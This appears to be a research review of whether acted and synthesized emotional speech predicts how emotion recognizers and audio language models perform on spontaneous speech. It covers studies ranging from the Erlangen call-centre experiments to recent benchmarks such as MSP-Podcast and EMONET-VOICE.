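Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% with the 11% that any one answer would get on average if people guessed among nine options. That baseline is too low because they identified the most popular answer after people had responded. If 17 people guessed at random, the most popular answer would get about a quarter of the votes. The 72% is still far above that, and the kappa values, which correct for guessing, also rise with intensity.

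The voice may not fully explain this result. In the spontaneous clips, revealing words also became more common as intensity rose, from an average rating of 0.65 in the mild clips to 1.52 in the intense ones. The mix of emotions changed with intensity too. For the intense clips, 45% of listeners' answers were "anger" and 24% were "sadness", but only 3% were "happiness". The study is therefore better evidence that strong spontaneous anger sounds distinct than that strong spontaneous joy does.

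The listeners in this study heard no acted clips. Juslin and colleagues instead compared their results with earlier research, and judged that agreement on intense spontaneous speech was at least similar to the accuracy usually found for acted speech. Two of them returned to the subject in a larger study of 384 clips recorded in the field. *Spontaneous vocal expressions from everyday life convey discrete emotions to listeners* (Juslin, Laukka and colleagues, 2020) again concluded that listeners can hear distinct emotions in spontaneous speech.

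Cong, Yurdum and colleagues found a larger difference with faces. They showed 2,408 people moving images of posed and spontaneous expressions by the same individuals, and the viewers recognised emotions much better from the posed ones. Faces may differ from voices in this respect, or the posed faces may have been more intense.

### Laughs, cries and screams

Juslin and colleagues left out laughs, cries and screams unless they occurred within a sentence. When actors make these sounds outside speech, they don't have to read a line, so reading can't explain any difference between acted and spontaneous sounds.

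Anikin and Lima (2018), in *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, compared 362 acted sounds with 427 authentic ones. They asked 154 listeners to tell the two apart in a balanced set of 278 sounds. The listeners were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations* reports 66% accuracy and gives a range of 65% to 72% for earlier results.

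The overall figure averages over large differences between emotions. Listeners did best with achievement, anger, fear and pleasure, which also had the largest acoustic differences. They did worse with amusement, disgust and sadness, where the acoustic differences were smaller. For a tester, an acted sob is therefore probably a better substitute for a real one than an acted cry of fear is.

Actors seem to underplay nonverbal sounds. Anikin and Lima found that higher and more variable pitch, a noisier tone and a less regular rhythm predicted authenticity. *Laugh like you mean it* similarly reports that spontaneous laughs are higher-pitched and longer than deliberate ones. In speech, however, Juslin and colleagues found that actors had the higher pitch. Telling every actor to hold back would therefore make some recordings worse.

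Anikin (2020), in *Human nonverbal vocalizations*, took authentic sounds from amateur online videos of events that no experimenter could ethically arrange, such as sports accidents and childbirth. He acknowledges that some of the people recorded may have been controlling their voices, and that listeners tended to take intense sounds for authentic. Some of the listeners' success at identifying authentic sounds may therefore have come from assuming that intense sounds were real, which worked for this collection because the real events were often extreme.

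A good actor can exploit that rule. *Listeners cannot discriminate acted from natural human screams* (Engelberg, 2017) reports the finding in its title, which seems to contradict the result for fear. Engelberg and Gouzoules got the same result in a later study, which Anikin discusses. Professional actors produced most of that study's acted screams, and the researchers chose screams for how they sounded rather than the emotion behind them. Both it and Anikin and Lima's study included few screams, so the disagreement may not mean much.

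Authentic sounds aren't always easier to recognise. In *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, Kamiloğlu and Sauter tested 14 positive emotions on 201 listeners and found that the posed version was easier to identify for some emotions and the spontaneous version for others.

### Everyday emotion is partly performed

All these comparisons assume that spontaneous recordings show emotion as people really feel it. Scherer and Bänziger, in *On the use of actor portrayals in research on emotional expression*, think this is naive. (Bänziger also worked on the intensity-matched studies, so the two sides of this debate overlap.)

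Scherer and Bänziger describe two kinds of influence on a voice. Bodily changes push it, as when a shock makes someone cry out. Social rules and the speaker's own aims pull it towards a form that other people will recognise and accept. A baby's cry is mostly push, but adults' expressions nearly always mix the two. Their example is a beauty contest, where the loser smiles for the winner's sake and the winner weeps and looks astonished, although both had hoped to win. A viewer who didn't know the custom could easily misread them both.

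People in research recordings also have reasons to perform. Guests on a television programme know that an audience is watching. Volunteers in a laboratory may hide a feeling they find embarrassing, or fake one to please the experimenter. Researchers rarely know how much this happens. With actors, they at least know what the speaker is trying to do, and they can give everyone the same task. Scherer and Bänziger conclude that acted and natural expressions differ only by degree.

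They add that acting can involve real feeling, and they recommend professional actors who work with a director and use method acting, drawing on their own memories to bring about some of the emotion. Without such preparation, acting may leave the speaker unmoved. In *Real vs. acted*, Wilting, Krahmer and Swerts found that people without professional training who acted cheerful or gloomy reported about the same mood afterwards as people who had read neutral sentences. Acting experience doesn't guarantee a realistic result, though. When Krahmer and Swerts tested experienced actors and novices, the novices looked more like people who weren't acting.

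*Vocal markers of emotion* (Scherer, 2013) gives better support for acted material. Scherer recorded speakers from three language groups in happy and sad moods, once by acting and once with the Velten mood induction technique. Happy and sad speech differed in energy, pitch, spectrum and timing in essentially the same way under both methods. The choice of method mattered much less than the emotion. But with only two emotions, the study had little chance of detecting the kind of interaction that Juslin and colleagues found, and Scherer describes the effects of such mood induction as often weak. Both methods also produce staged speech, so their agreement can't show that either resembles speech outside the laboratory.

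### How far the defence goes

Scherer and Bänziger's argument is a valid objection to treating field recordings as genuine and acted ones as fake. It also applies to the matched comparisons. Most of the intense spontaneous clips in the first study came from online documentaries, television programmes and interviews, and some of those speakers were probably performing for the camera. That would have made the spontaneous clips more like the acted ones, so the true difference between performed and unperformed emotion may be larger than the one Juslin and colleagues measured.

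The argument doesn't explain why any difference remained. If everyday speech and acting mixed feeling and performance in the same way, listeners should have found them equally genuine once intensity was matched, and happiness and sadness should have been equally far apart in both. The argument also doesn't undermine Anikin and Lima's result, since their listeners could tell authentic sounds from acted ones even though some of the authentic sounds may have been partly deliberate.

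Scherer and Bänziger accept that portrayals differ from spontaneous expressions, but want to use portrayals to study the shared code by which people signal emotions to each other. For this, researchers keep the clips whose emotions listeners recognise best. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objected that researchers in one influential study had tried to classify only 16.9% of the voice samples they recorded. Scherer and Bänziger reply that people have to be able to understand a code, so studying it requires recognisable examples.

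That is a fair reply for research on the code. But they also suggest using such collections to evaluate software that detects emotion, and the selection is a serious problem for that use. A system that does well on the most recognisable sixth of the actors' recordings could do badly on the rest, and even worse on real callers.

People also perform in everyday life, and this counts against the usual way of directing actors. The man whose wife has collapsed is trying to sound composed and polite, which makes the fear in his voice harder to recognise. The actor delivering the same line has been told to make her panic obvious.

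The developer could instead ask her to play someone who is terrified and doesn't want to make a fuss. *Introducing the Oxford Vocal (OxVoc) Sounds database* cites Scherer's suggestion that features such as intensity may be unavoidable in acted voices. Juslin and colleagues, however, see no reason in principle why researchers couldn't record mild portrayals, and some of the collections they used already contain them. But the acoustic differences they found were all in mild and medium speech, so a restrained performance could still have the wrong pattern of pitch, loudness and pauses. The developer would need recordings of real callers to find out.

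## Do emotion recognizers tested on acted speech work on spontaneous speech?

The developer of the medical line might add an emotion recognizer so that the assistant transfers callers who sound distressed to a nurse. In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg planned a similar system for call centres, which would detect anger and transfer customers to a person before they hung up. The software worked well on acted anger but much less well on people who were annoyed with a machine.

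### The Erlangen experiments

In an early test on acted speech, a recognizer from Huber and Batliner's group separated emotional from neutral speech with 87% accuracy, even for speakers it hadn't heard in training. *Recognition of emotion in a realistic dialogue scenario* (Huber, Batliner and colleagues, 2000) then applied a similar approach to Wizard-of-Oz recordings of 39 people trying to make appointments with a faulty system. A small neural network used measurements of pitch, energy, timing and pauses, and the grammatical class of each word.

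The network's average recall was 66% on five speakers who weren't in its training data. Recall is the share of a class's examples that a recognizer identifies correctly, and guessing between two classes gives an average of 50%. The network identified only 52% of the emotional sentences. Huber and colleagues also ran a larger test with simpler measurements, leaving each speaker out of training once. Average recall fell to 60%, and for one group of speakers it was 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

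Batliner and colleagues later compared acted, read and Wizard-of-Oz speech word by word. They trained and tested a separate classifier on each kind, using the same 91 measurements of prosody.

| | Actor | Readers | Wizard-of-Oz speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of speakers | 1 | 19 | 24 |
| Neutral words classified correctly | 95.6% | 82.0% | 75.4% |
| Emotional words classified correctly | 91.5% | 71.6% | 70.6% |
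| All words classified correctly | 95.4% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

Accuracy falls as the speech becomes more realistic, but unevenly. For emotional words, it drops by 20 points between the actor and the readers, and by only one point between the readers and the Wizard-of-Oz speakers. The readers were also performing, with sentences taken from the actor's angry turns, so most of the drop is between two kinds of performed speech rather than between performed speech and real annoyance.

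The number of speakers may explain much of the difference. A classifier trained on one man has to learn only how he sounds when he acts angry. Batliner and colleagues say the score was lower for the 19 readers because each had their own way of sounding angry and they had less acting experience. The actor's overall score also overstates how well the classifier worked, because about 94% of his words were neutral and a program that always answered "neutral" would have scored 94%.

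The meaning of "emotional" also changed between the columns. For the actor and the readers, every word in an angry sentence counted as emotional, because the speaker had to sound angry. In the Wizard-of-Oz recordings, annotators marked words with unusual delivery, such as exaggerated clarity, strong emphasis or a pause in the middle of a phrase. The 73.2% therefore measures how well the classifier detected unusual delivery. The classifier would probably have done worse at detecting anger, since an angry person can speak in an ordinary voice.

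The experiments are good evidence that a recognizer's high score on an actor's speech does little to predict its score on the speech of irritated users, but they don't reliably show how much of the difference comes from acting.

### Why the researchers stopped looking for anger

Huber and colleagues suggest that acted anger is easier to recognize because actors can only use their voices to express it. The Wizard-of-Oz speakers could also swear at the system or comment on its behaviour. They wanted an appointment, so when the system failed they often rephrased the request or repeated it without changing their tone. In a questionnaire, speakers reported becoming frustrated and then annoyed, but they thought they were talking to a computer and didn't try to show it how they felt.

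Batliner and colleagues also doubted that pure anger was common enough to be a sensible target. They cited a study by Scherer and Ceschi of airline passengers complaining about lost luggage, in which neither the passengers nor the staff reported a single, unmixed emotion. They also argued that by the time a customer is openly furious, it is probably too late to save the call.

The researchers instead looked for any sign of "trouble in communication". Because the system kept repeating its errors, they could see which habits, such as repeating themselves, became more common as people lost patience. None of the 322 repetitions came in the opening phase, when the system was still cooperative, and about a quarter came in each of the third, fourth and fifth phases. The share fell to 15% in the last phase, perhaps because some speakers had given up trying to get through.

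The researchers wrote a program that detected repetition by comparing the dates and times in successive utterances. When they combined it with the prosody classifier, recall for troubled turns rose from 72.8% to 80.0%. Some of this improvement probably came from the labeling, because turns with repetitions now counted as troubled, and the same automatic comparison seems to have supplied both the label and the prediction.

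The group also had no outside measure of trouble, such as whether a customer gave up. Batliner and colleagues mention an AT&T phone system, How May I Help You, whose researchers counted a call as troubled if the caller hung up, a person had to take over, or the task failed. A recognizer that predicted those events would have predictive validity, regardless of what it detected in the voice.

Summarising the field in *A Taxonomy of Applications that Utilize Emotional Awareness* (2006), Batliner, Burkhardt and colleagues reported that emotion recognizers scored up to 100% on acted speech. On realistic speech, recognizers typically scored under 80% with two classes and under 60% with four, unless the researchers kept only the clear cases.

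### When "spontaneous" means improvised

A later result seems to show the opposite. In *Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition in Speech*, Mangalam and Guha (2017) trained a classifier to recognize four emotions. It was right for 73.0% of "spontaneous" speech but only 56.8% of scripted speech. They concluded that emotion is easier to detect when people speak spontaneously.

Mangalam and Guha's recordings came from IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of 151 conversations between ten actors. The actors improvised about half of the conversations, which Mangalam and Guha called spontaneous, and followed a script in the rest. Because both halves are acted, the result concerns the effect of a script and can't show that real emotion is easier to recognize than acted emotion. The size of the effect also depended on the method. Another standard classifier scored 66.0% on improvised speech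 and 62.1% on scripted speech.

Labels such as "in the wild" need the same caution. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared recognizers on 35 collections and classified seven of them as in-the-wild. One of the seven is MELD, which consists of acted dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*.

### Recognition on natural speech today

MSP-Podcast, a collection of short podcast clips, is now the main test of recognizers on natural speech. Its latest version has 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, and at least five people labeled each clip, according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026). The clips are natural inputs, although some podcasters may perform for their audience.

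In 2025, the collection's creators ran a public competition, which 93 teams entered (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*). The test had 3,200 clips divided equally among eight emotions (*MATER*, 2025, a paper by one of the teams), so guessing would get 12.5% right. The winning system got 43.2%. It combined 14 models, most of which used a transcript as well as the sound (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025, *MEDUSA*).

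Many of these studies report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for an emotion is high only if the recognizer finds most of the clips with that emotion and is usually right when it reports that emotion. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all the emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one. The winning system's macro-F1 was 0.432 on the organisers' test, but 0.472 on a test the team made from other clips in the same collection. So even a test on natural speech can somewhat overestimate how well a recognizer will do on other natural speech.

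Scores have not risen much since then. Bellver-Soler, Martín-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Audio System One Model*, tested 15 systems on 3,113 podcast clips, and the best reached a macro-F1 of about 0.40. Among audio language models (language models that accept sound as input) not specially trained for the task, the best reached 0.31. The clips differ from those in the competition, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

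Emotion recognizers score far higher on acted speech than on spontaneous speech. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model, on each of their 35 collections separately. Its average macro-F1 was 66.0 out of 100 on the acted collections and 40.1 on those they counted as in-the-wild. It scored 91.1 on CREMA-D, in which 91 speakers act six emotions with scripted lines, and 29.2 on MSP-Podcast.

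The gap in these benchmark scores is therefore still large, a quarter century after the Erlangen experiments. We can't say exactly how much it has narrowed, because the tasks have changed. Getting 43% right with eight emotions may well be harder than getting 60% right with four.

### Training on actors and testing on podcasts

A recognizer might do badly on podcasts because it was trained on acted speech, or because podcasts are difficult for any recognizer. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2-Audio on four collections and tested each version on all four, which helps separate these explanations. The table gives macro-F1 for three of the test sets.

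| Training collection | CREMA-D (acted) | IEMOCAP (acted) | MSP-Podcast (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (acted) | 91.1 | 79.9 | 25.8 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | 76.8 | 82.4 | 31.5 |
| MELD (sitcom) | 86.6 | 81.6 | 34.1 |
| MSP-Podcast (natural) | 78.6 | 68.1 | 29.2 |

The version trained on podcasts did much better on the actors in CREMA-D than on other podcasts, and it did worse on podcasts than the versions trained on IEMOCAP and the sitcom. So training on actors can't be the only reason the models did poorly on podcasts.

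But the table probably understates the value of natural training data. Zhang and colleagues used one training recipe throughout, which seems to have worked poorly for the podcasts. The best systems that Bellver-Soler and colleagues trained on the same collection scored about 40 on this scale. Training a different model, Audio Flamingo 3, on podcasts lowered its podcast score from 28.7 to 19.1.

Acted tests can also mislead developers who are choosing between models. Of these four versions, the one trained on CREMA-D scored best on CREMA-D but did worst on podcasts. It had the advantage of a test much like its training data, but developers often test models this way.

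Model rankings sometimes carry over from acted to spontaneous speech. Qwen2-Audio beat Audio Flamingo 3 on both CREMA-D (acted) and MSP-Podcast (spontaneous) after training on each. *EmoS* (2026) reports that its model fell from 83.8% on synthesized speech to 62.9% on real speech from YouTube, but still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 43.3% on the real speech.

### Separating the causes

Acted and natural collections differ in their scripts, speakers, speaking styles and recording conditions, as *AffectDF* (2026) points out about MSP-Podcast and an acted collection. In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt to separate these differences, using calls much like those on the medical line. They asked three AI models to judge whether eye patients sounded frustrated in each turn of routine follow-up calls from an automated agent, and gave the models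 the same task with turns from IEMOCAP.

About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long, compared with 13% of the actors' lines. Michael and colleagues therefore built an acted set with roughly the same mix of lengths as the patients' turns. Each set had 150 turns, about half of them frustrated. The models still scored 8.1 percentage points lower on the patients' turns (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.6 points).

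That gap is much smaller than the Erlangen group's 21 points, from 87% to 66%. But Michael and colleagues matched their two sets more closely and used general-purpose models that were not specially trained on either. The smaller gap may be due more to a fairer comparison than to progress with natural speech.

The phone line is unlikely to explain the gap, even though the patients were on the phone and the actors were in a studio. When Michael and colleagues gave the acted recordings the narrow frequency range and compression of a phone line, one model's score fell from 83.3% to 82.2%, and another's rose from 80.0% to 83.3%. However, the simulation didn't include background noise or a connection that cuts out.

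Ambiguous labels don't explain much of it either. Three people labeled every turn in both sets, and they all agreed on 78.5% of the patients' turns and 82.0% of the actors'.

Ambiguity matters more in collections with many emotions. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* measures how widely listeners' votes are spread, from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the votes are evenly divided among all the emotions. In each part of MSP-Podcast, between 20% and 34% of the clips scored above 0.6. If listeners hear a clip as angry, disgusted and neutral in almost equal numbers, a recognizer can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Acted collections usually avoid this problem by labeling each clip with the emotion the actor was asked to portray, even if listeners hear something else.

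Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues handled the ambiguity by training their models on the full set of votes. Training four of the models on a single label per clip instead lowered average macro-F1 by about 8% in relative terms. Rare emotions may also have the least reliable labels. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), annotators agreed well on happiness but poorly on anger, and the recognizers also failed on the rarer emotions.

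If some emotions are more common in one dataset than in another, accuracy can differ even when a recognizer is equally good on both kinds of speech. Dhamyal, Memon and colleagues (2019), in *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion*, trained the same design of recognizer on acted speech from IEMOCAP and on natural speech from podcasts and television. Accuracy was 72% on the acted speech and 52.4% on the natural speech. But half of the natural training clips were happy. If the test clips had the same mix, always answering "happy" would have scored about 50%. On IEMOCAP, always answering with the most common emotion would have scored only 31%.

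How often each emotion occurs also affects how useful a recognizer is in practice. Michael and colleagues labeled 24 more calls without balancing them, and only 11.5% of the turns were frustrated. They had picked all their calls for signs of dissatisfaction, so the share is probably even lower in ordinary calls.

Suppose a recognizer correctly classifies 75% of frustrated turns and 75% of the others. In a test where half the turns are frustrated, 75% of the turns it flags are frustrated. If only 11.5% of turns are frustrated, then in 1,000 turns it flags 86 of the 115 frustrated ones and 221 of the other 885. Only 28% of the turns it flags are now frustrated, although the recognizer hasn't changed.

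Weaker emotion in spontaneous speech probably explains some of the remaining gap, but none of these studies matched acted and natural speech for intensity the way Juslin and colleagues did. Researchers got higher scores when they kept only prototypical examples, which fits this explanation. Ambiguous labels could also explain that result, since listeners often disagree about weak emotions.

### Different cues in the voice and the words

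Acted and natural speech may also give a recognizer different cues. Dhamyal and colleagues' recognizer was designed to give more weight to the most informative speech sounds. It relied more on vowels in acted speech and more on consonants such as "t" and "th" in natural speech. This fits the differences Jürgens and colleagues found in actors' vowels, but the acted and natural recordings also had different speakers and recording conditions.

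The words are another cue, and many acted collections remove it by having actors say the same sentences in every emotion. When Bellver-Soler and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best of the untrained audio language models on podcasts, only a transcript of each clip, it kept 84% of its score. They then tested the models on 17 other collections, mostly acted with fixed sentences, where the transcript was useless. Qwen2-Audio scored higher than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on these collections, although it had scored lower on podcasts. Both differences were small, but they show how a test with fixed sentences could favour the wrong model.

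Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked Qwen2-Audio to transcribe each clip before naming the emotion. Transcribing first lowered its score on 22 of 28 acted collections but raised it on six of the seven collections they counted as in-the-wild. So an acted test with fixed sentences can underestimate how well a model will work in use, if the model relies on words and real speakers choose words that reveal their feelings.

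Patients on the phone often don't put their frustration into words. In Michael and colleagues' recordings, two patients answered similar questions with "Some of the time", and annotators heard frustration in only one of them. A transcript would not show that difference. Across 30 calls, five models working from transcripts each flagged only three or four of the 39 frustrated one-word turns. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, missed fewer frustrated turns overall when given the audio and instructions to attend to the delivery.

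The models had the same trouble with actors' speech. Given only the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 9.5% of the patients' frustrated one-word turns and 11.1% of the actors'. Acted speech can therefore reveal this failure, but the usual collection has too few lines that short to show it. The developer of the medical line could make the test more useful by having the same actor answer in one or two words as often as real callers do.

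## Does synthesized emotional speech behave like human speech?

The developer of the medical line could also use a speech synthesizer instead of an actor. It can produce thousands of panicked calls, in any wording, without recording real distress. But the test is only useful if the assistant reacts to a synthesized frightened voice roughly as it would to a human one, and the evidence on this is mixed.

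### How a synthesizer produces emotion

Many current synthesizers work in three steps. First, a language model reads the text and predicts a sequence of speech tokens, which are codes for short slices of sound. The system in *FlexiVoice* (2026) chooses from 16,384 possible tokens. The user can steer this step with a written instruction such as "sound frightened", a reference recording to imitate, or both. A second network then turns the tokens into a spectrogram, which maps the energy at each frequency over time. Finally, a program called a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

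In the synthesizer CosyVoice2, emotion comes mainly from the first step, the token predictor. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, gave an emotional reference to only one step at a time. When only the token predictor received it, the loudness curves differed clearly between emotions (an agreement of 0.31, where 1 means identical). When only the second network received it, the curves largely overlapped (0.74).

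The signal can depart from human speech at any step. The token predictor may produce a delivery that no frightened person would use, and the vocoder may leave artifacts in the audio. Most systems also apply a single emotion to the whole utterance. Wang and colleagues give the example "I'm glad you came, but I wish it weren't so late". A person might say this with warmth and then mild frustration, but a synthesizer set to sound happy will usually sound cheerful throughout. It would be hard to request a caller who stays composed until his voice cracks on one word.

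Listeners can often tell that speech is synthesized. In *The State Of TTS* (2025), they judged clips from the open-source system F5-TTS to be human 47% of the time, and no open-source system came close to the rate for human recordings. But the re-enacted radio interviews showed that a recording can sound real and still be a poor substitute for real speech, so testing how software responds is more useful than asking listeners whether a clip sounds human.

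### Testing a recognizer on synthesized emotion

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech*, tested emotion2vec, a widely used open-source emotion recognizer. They had GPT-4o write 3,028 sentences and two synthesizers speak them with various emotions. Emotion2vec did well on human recordings but poorly on the synthesized clips. The researchers tested four explanations for the gap.

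The first was that the synthesizers hadn't expressed the emotions clearly. Four graduate students discarded clips that didn't clearly convey the intended emotion, but recognition of the rest was still poor. The check was lenient because the students knew which emotion to listen for. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025), 40 people had to identify the emotion themselves. They were right for 58.1% of clips from CosyVoice2, one of the synthesizers Ge and colleagues used, and for 70.8% of human recordings. Many of the synthesized clips had words that conflicted with the voice, which may have made the emotion harder to identify.

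A shortage of training examples for disgust, fear and surprise couldn't explain the result either, because emotion2vec's accuracy also fell for happiness, anger and sadness, which had plenty of examples.

The third possible explanation for the poor recognition was unfamiliar wording, since a language model had written the sentences. To test this, Ge and colleagues transcribed TESS, a collection of recordings in which two speakers say the same neutral sentences with seven emotions, and had the synthesizers speak the transcripts. Recognition remained poor even though the synthesized speech used the same words as the recordings.

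The remaining factor was the sound itself. The researchers trained one version of emotion2vec on human recordings from three collections, including TESS and IEMOCAP, and another on synthesized copies of those recordings. They again removed synthesized clips with unclear emotion.

| Training speech | Human IEMOCAP | Synthesized IEMOCAP | Human TESS | Synthesized TESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 71.28% | 49.58% | 99.64% | 15.31% |
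| Synthesized | 55.67% | 89.20% | 15.00% | 91.84% |

Guessing among seven emotions would be right about 14% of the time, so each version was almost useless on the kind of TESS recording it wasn't trained on. The version trained on synthesized speech recognised all of the neutral human clips in TESS but almost none of the emotional ones.

TESS is an extreme case, though, because it has only two speakers and very repetitive wording. A recognizer can score highly on it by learning those two speakers' habits. On IEMOCAP, which has ten speakers and more varied sentences, accuracy fell by 22 points in one direction and 34 in the other. Those are still serious losses, but the recognizer remained well above chance for four emotions.

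### What did the recognizer react to?

Ge and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal representations, on emotion2vec. One probe distinguished synthesized from human clips with 99.81% accuracy, and another identified the vocoder with 96.25% accuracy, but a probe for emotion reached only 59.86%. The researchers conclude that emotion2vec captures which vocoder produced the sound more clearly than it captures the emotion. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first probe had only two possible answers and the emotion probe had more.

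The probe shows that a difference exists, but not that it causes the errors. A probe might also separate two collections of human speech because they were recorded with different microphones. Ge and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by rebuilding the human TESS recordings through part of the CosyVoice2 pipeline. They seem to have used a different version of emotion2vec in this test, since it scored 83.93% on the original recordings instead of 99.64%.

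Accuracy was 82.43% when the researchers rebuilt a recording from its own spectrogram using only the vocoder, and 84.07% when they started from the recording's own speech tokens. It fell to 34.57% when the language model predicted the tokens from text, even with the original recording as the reference to imitate. A second synthesizer, IndexTTS2, gave a similar result.

This makes it unlikely that vocoder artifacts caused the recognizer's errors, although the probe could detect them easily. Emotion2vec performed well on synthesized audio when the tokens came from a human performance. Its performance dropped when the delivery was machine-generated, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the token predictor largely determines the emotion.

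Unclear emotion also mattered more than it appeared to in the first check. After the annotators removed unclear clips from this test, accuracy rose from 34.57% to about 50%, closing roughly a third of the gap. The rest of the gap may exist because the synthesizer's delivery is unlike any human's, or only because it is unlike that of the two TESS speakers. Having new actors record the same sentences would help separate these explanations.

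### Results that complicate the story

Commercial synthesizers did better. On TESS sentences, emotion2vec recognised 46.42% of the emotions in speech from GPT-4o mini TTS and 64.16% of those in speech from GPT-4o Audio. So a failure with one synthesizer doesn't mean all synthesized speech will fail equally badly.

The gap also depends on the system under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher on the synthesized versions than on the human recordings (72.02% versus 65.10% on IEMOCAP, and 26.53% versus 22.14% on TESS). Ge and colleagues write that even the most advanced systems show a significant gap between human and synthesized speech, but these figures don't support that for Gemini. We can't conclude much from its TESS scores, because both are low. On IEMOCAP, the synthesized clips may have been easier because annotators removed unclear synthesized clips but not unclear human recordings.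 Gemini may also have relied on the words, which were the same in both versions.

Training on both human and synthesized speech did not fully solve the problem in a study by Ge and colleagues. Their classifier averaged 73.14% on human speech and 88.73% on synthesized speech from the same collections. They then tested it on synthesized versions of CREMA-D, another acted collection, after training that had included the human CREMA-D recordings but no synthesized ones. Accuracy was 32.77% with synthesizers used in training and 49.38% with new ones. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, did better after the same kind of training, at 68.92% and 57.07%, but still scored well below its 82.24% on the human recordings.

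All the human recordings in these comparisons were acted, so the study doesn't show how far synthesized or acted speech is from spontaneous emotional speech. Recognizers trained on actors also do badly on podcasts, but they could be failing there for different reasons, so this doesn't show that synthesized speech is similar to podcasts.

### Checking the emotion automatically

Testers may not want to pay people to listen to thousands of synthesized clips. Developers of speech synthesizers often use the emotion2vec model instead, measuring how close its representation of a new clip is to that of a reference recording. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score measures emotion. They compared a reference clip with two others by the same speaker, one with the same emotion but different words, and one with the same words but a different emotion. With recordings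 from CREMA-D, the clip with the same emotion scored as closer to the reference only 3.38% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Later versions of emotion2vec were less sensitive to wording on another collection, but they did little better than guessing on it. Tsai and colleagues also found that the scores agreed poorly with people's judgments of synthesized clips. A high score for "fear" may therefore mean only that the clip resembles the reference in its words or speaker.

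A test can also be circular if the synthesizer was trained using labels from the recognizer being tested. According to Ge and colleagues, developers of open-source synthesizers often use emotion2vec's labels as rewards in training. If emotion2vec then performs well on speech from one of those synthesizers, that is weak evidence that it will perform well on human callers.

### When a synthesizer plays an actor

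Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *EMONET-VOICE*, built a benchmark entirely from synthesized speech. They told GPT-4o Audio that it was an actor auditioning for a film, and asked it to perform texts that evoke 40 emotions and mental states. The collection has more than 4,500 hours of speech in four languages and 11 voices. For the benchmark, people with psychology degrees labeled 12,600 of the clips, judging whether one given emotion was absent, mild or intense in each.

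The main advantage of synthesized speech is privacy. The benchmark includes shame, pain and sexual desire, which researchers could hardly record from real people on this scale. It also covers many more emotions than the six to eight in most acted collections.

However, the annotators agreed very little. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 1 when ratings agree perfectly, was 0.14. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute this to how subtle the 40 categories are, which is plausible, since even human speakers may not convey "contemplation" reliably. But the synthesizer may also have expressed the emotions poorly. Without human recordings labeled by the same people, we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

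Agreement between models and annotators also varied a lot by emotion. Averaged over seven models, the correlation with human ratings was 0.617 for teasing and 0.118 for concentration. GPT-4o Audio declined to rate 27.59% of the clips, and the commercial recognizer Hume Voice declined 39.16%, often for emotions such as sexual desire and intoxication. A developer who considered only the rated clips would miss the sensitive cases the benchmark was meant to cover.

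Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Synthesized voices may differ subtly from human ones, so results may not carry over to spontaneous speech. The clips are portrayals based on acting scenarios and reflect one generator's abilities and biases. The 11 voices don't cover the range of human ages, accents and dialects. The labels describe the emotion listeners perceived, since the synthesizer had no known feeling to compare them with.

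For the medical line, the most important limitation may be the acting prompt, which asked for strong emotion from the start of each clip. Speech synthesized this way doesn't need a human actor, but it still follows the direction that makes acted panic so unlike a caller trying to stay composed.

### Text dominance

An audio language model can also judge emotion from the words alone. Text dominance is the tendency to follow the words when the voice conveys a different emotion. If a synthesized caller says "I'm terrified" in a terrified voice and the assistant transfers the call, the developer may conclude that the assistant detected fear in the voice. But it might also have transferred the call if the caller had said those words flatly.

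Corrêa and colleagues synthesized each of 104 sentences in an angry, happy, neutral and sad voice, so a sentence about adopting a puppy could sound sad. They told four audio language models to judge only the tone of voice, but the models still mostly answered with the emotion of the words. Their answers had an association of 0.65 with the emotion in the words and 0.08 with the emotion in the voice, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A recognizer that used only the sound got about half of the clips right, so the voices did carry usable information.

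However, human listeners recognised only 39.4% of the emotions in speech from StyleTTS2, one of the three synthesizers. If a model gets such a clip wrong, the error may be partly due to the synthesizer.

Text dominance also appears with human recordings, so it isn't just an artefact of synthesized speech. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used acted speech with neutral words and emotional voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested on this task, identified 34.9% of the emotions from the audio, compared with 16.9% for always choosing the most common emotion. Ge and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio averaged 73.3% on two collections whose wording usually revealed the emotion, but only 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, where it didn't.

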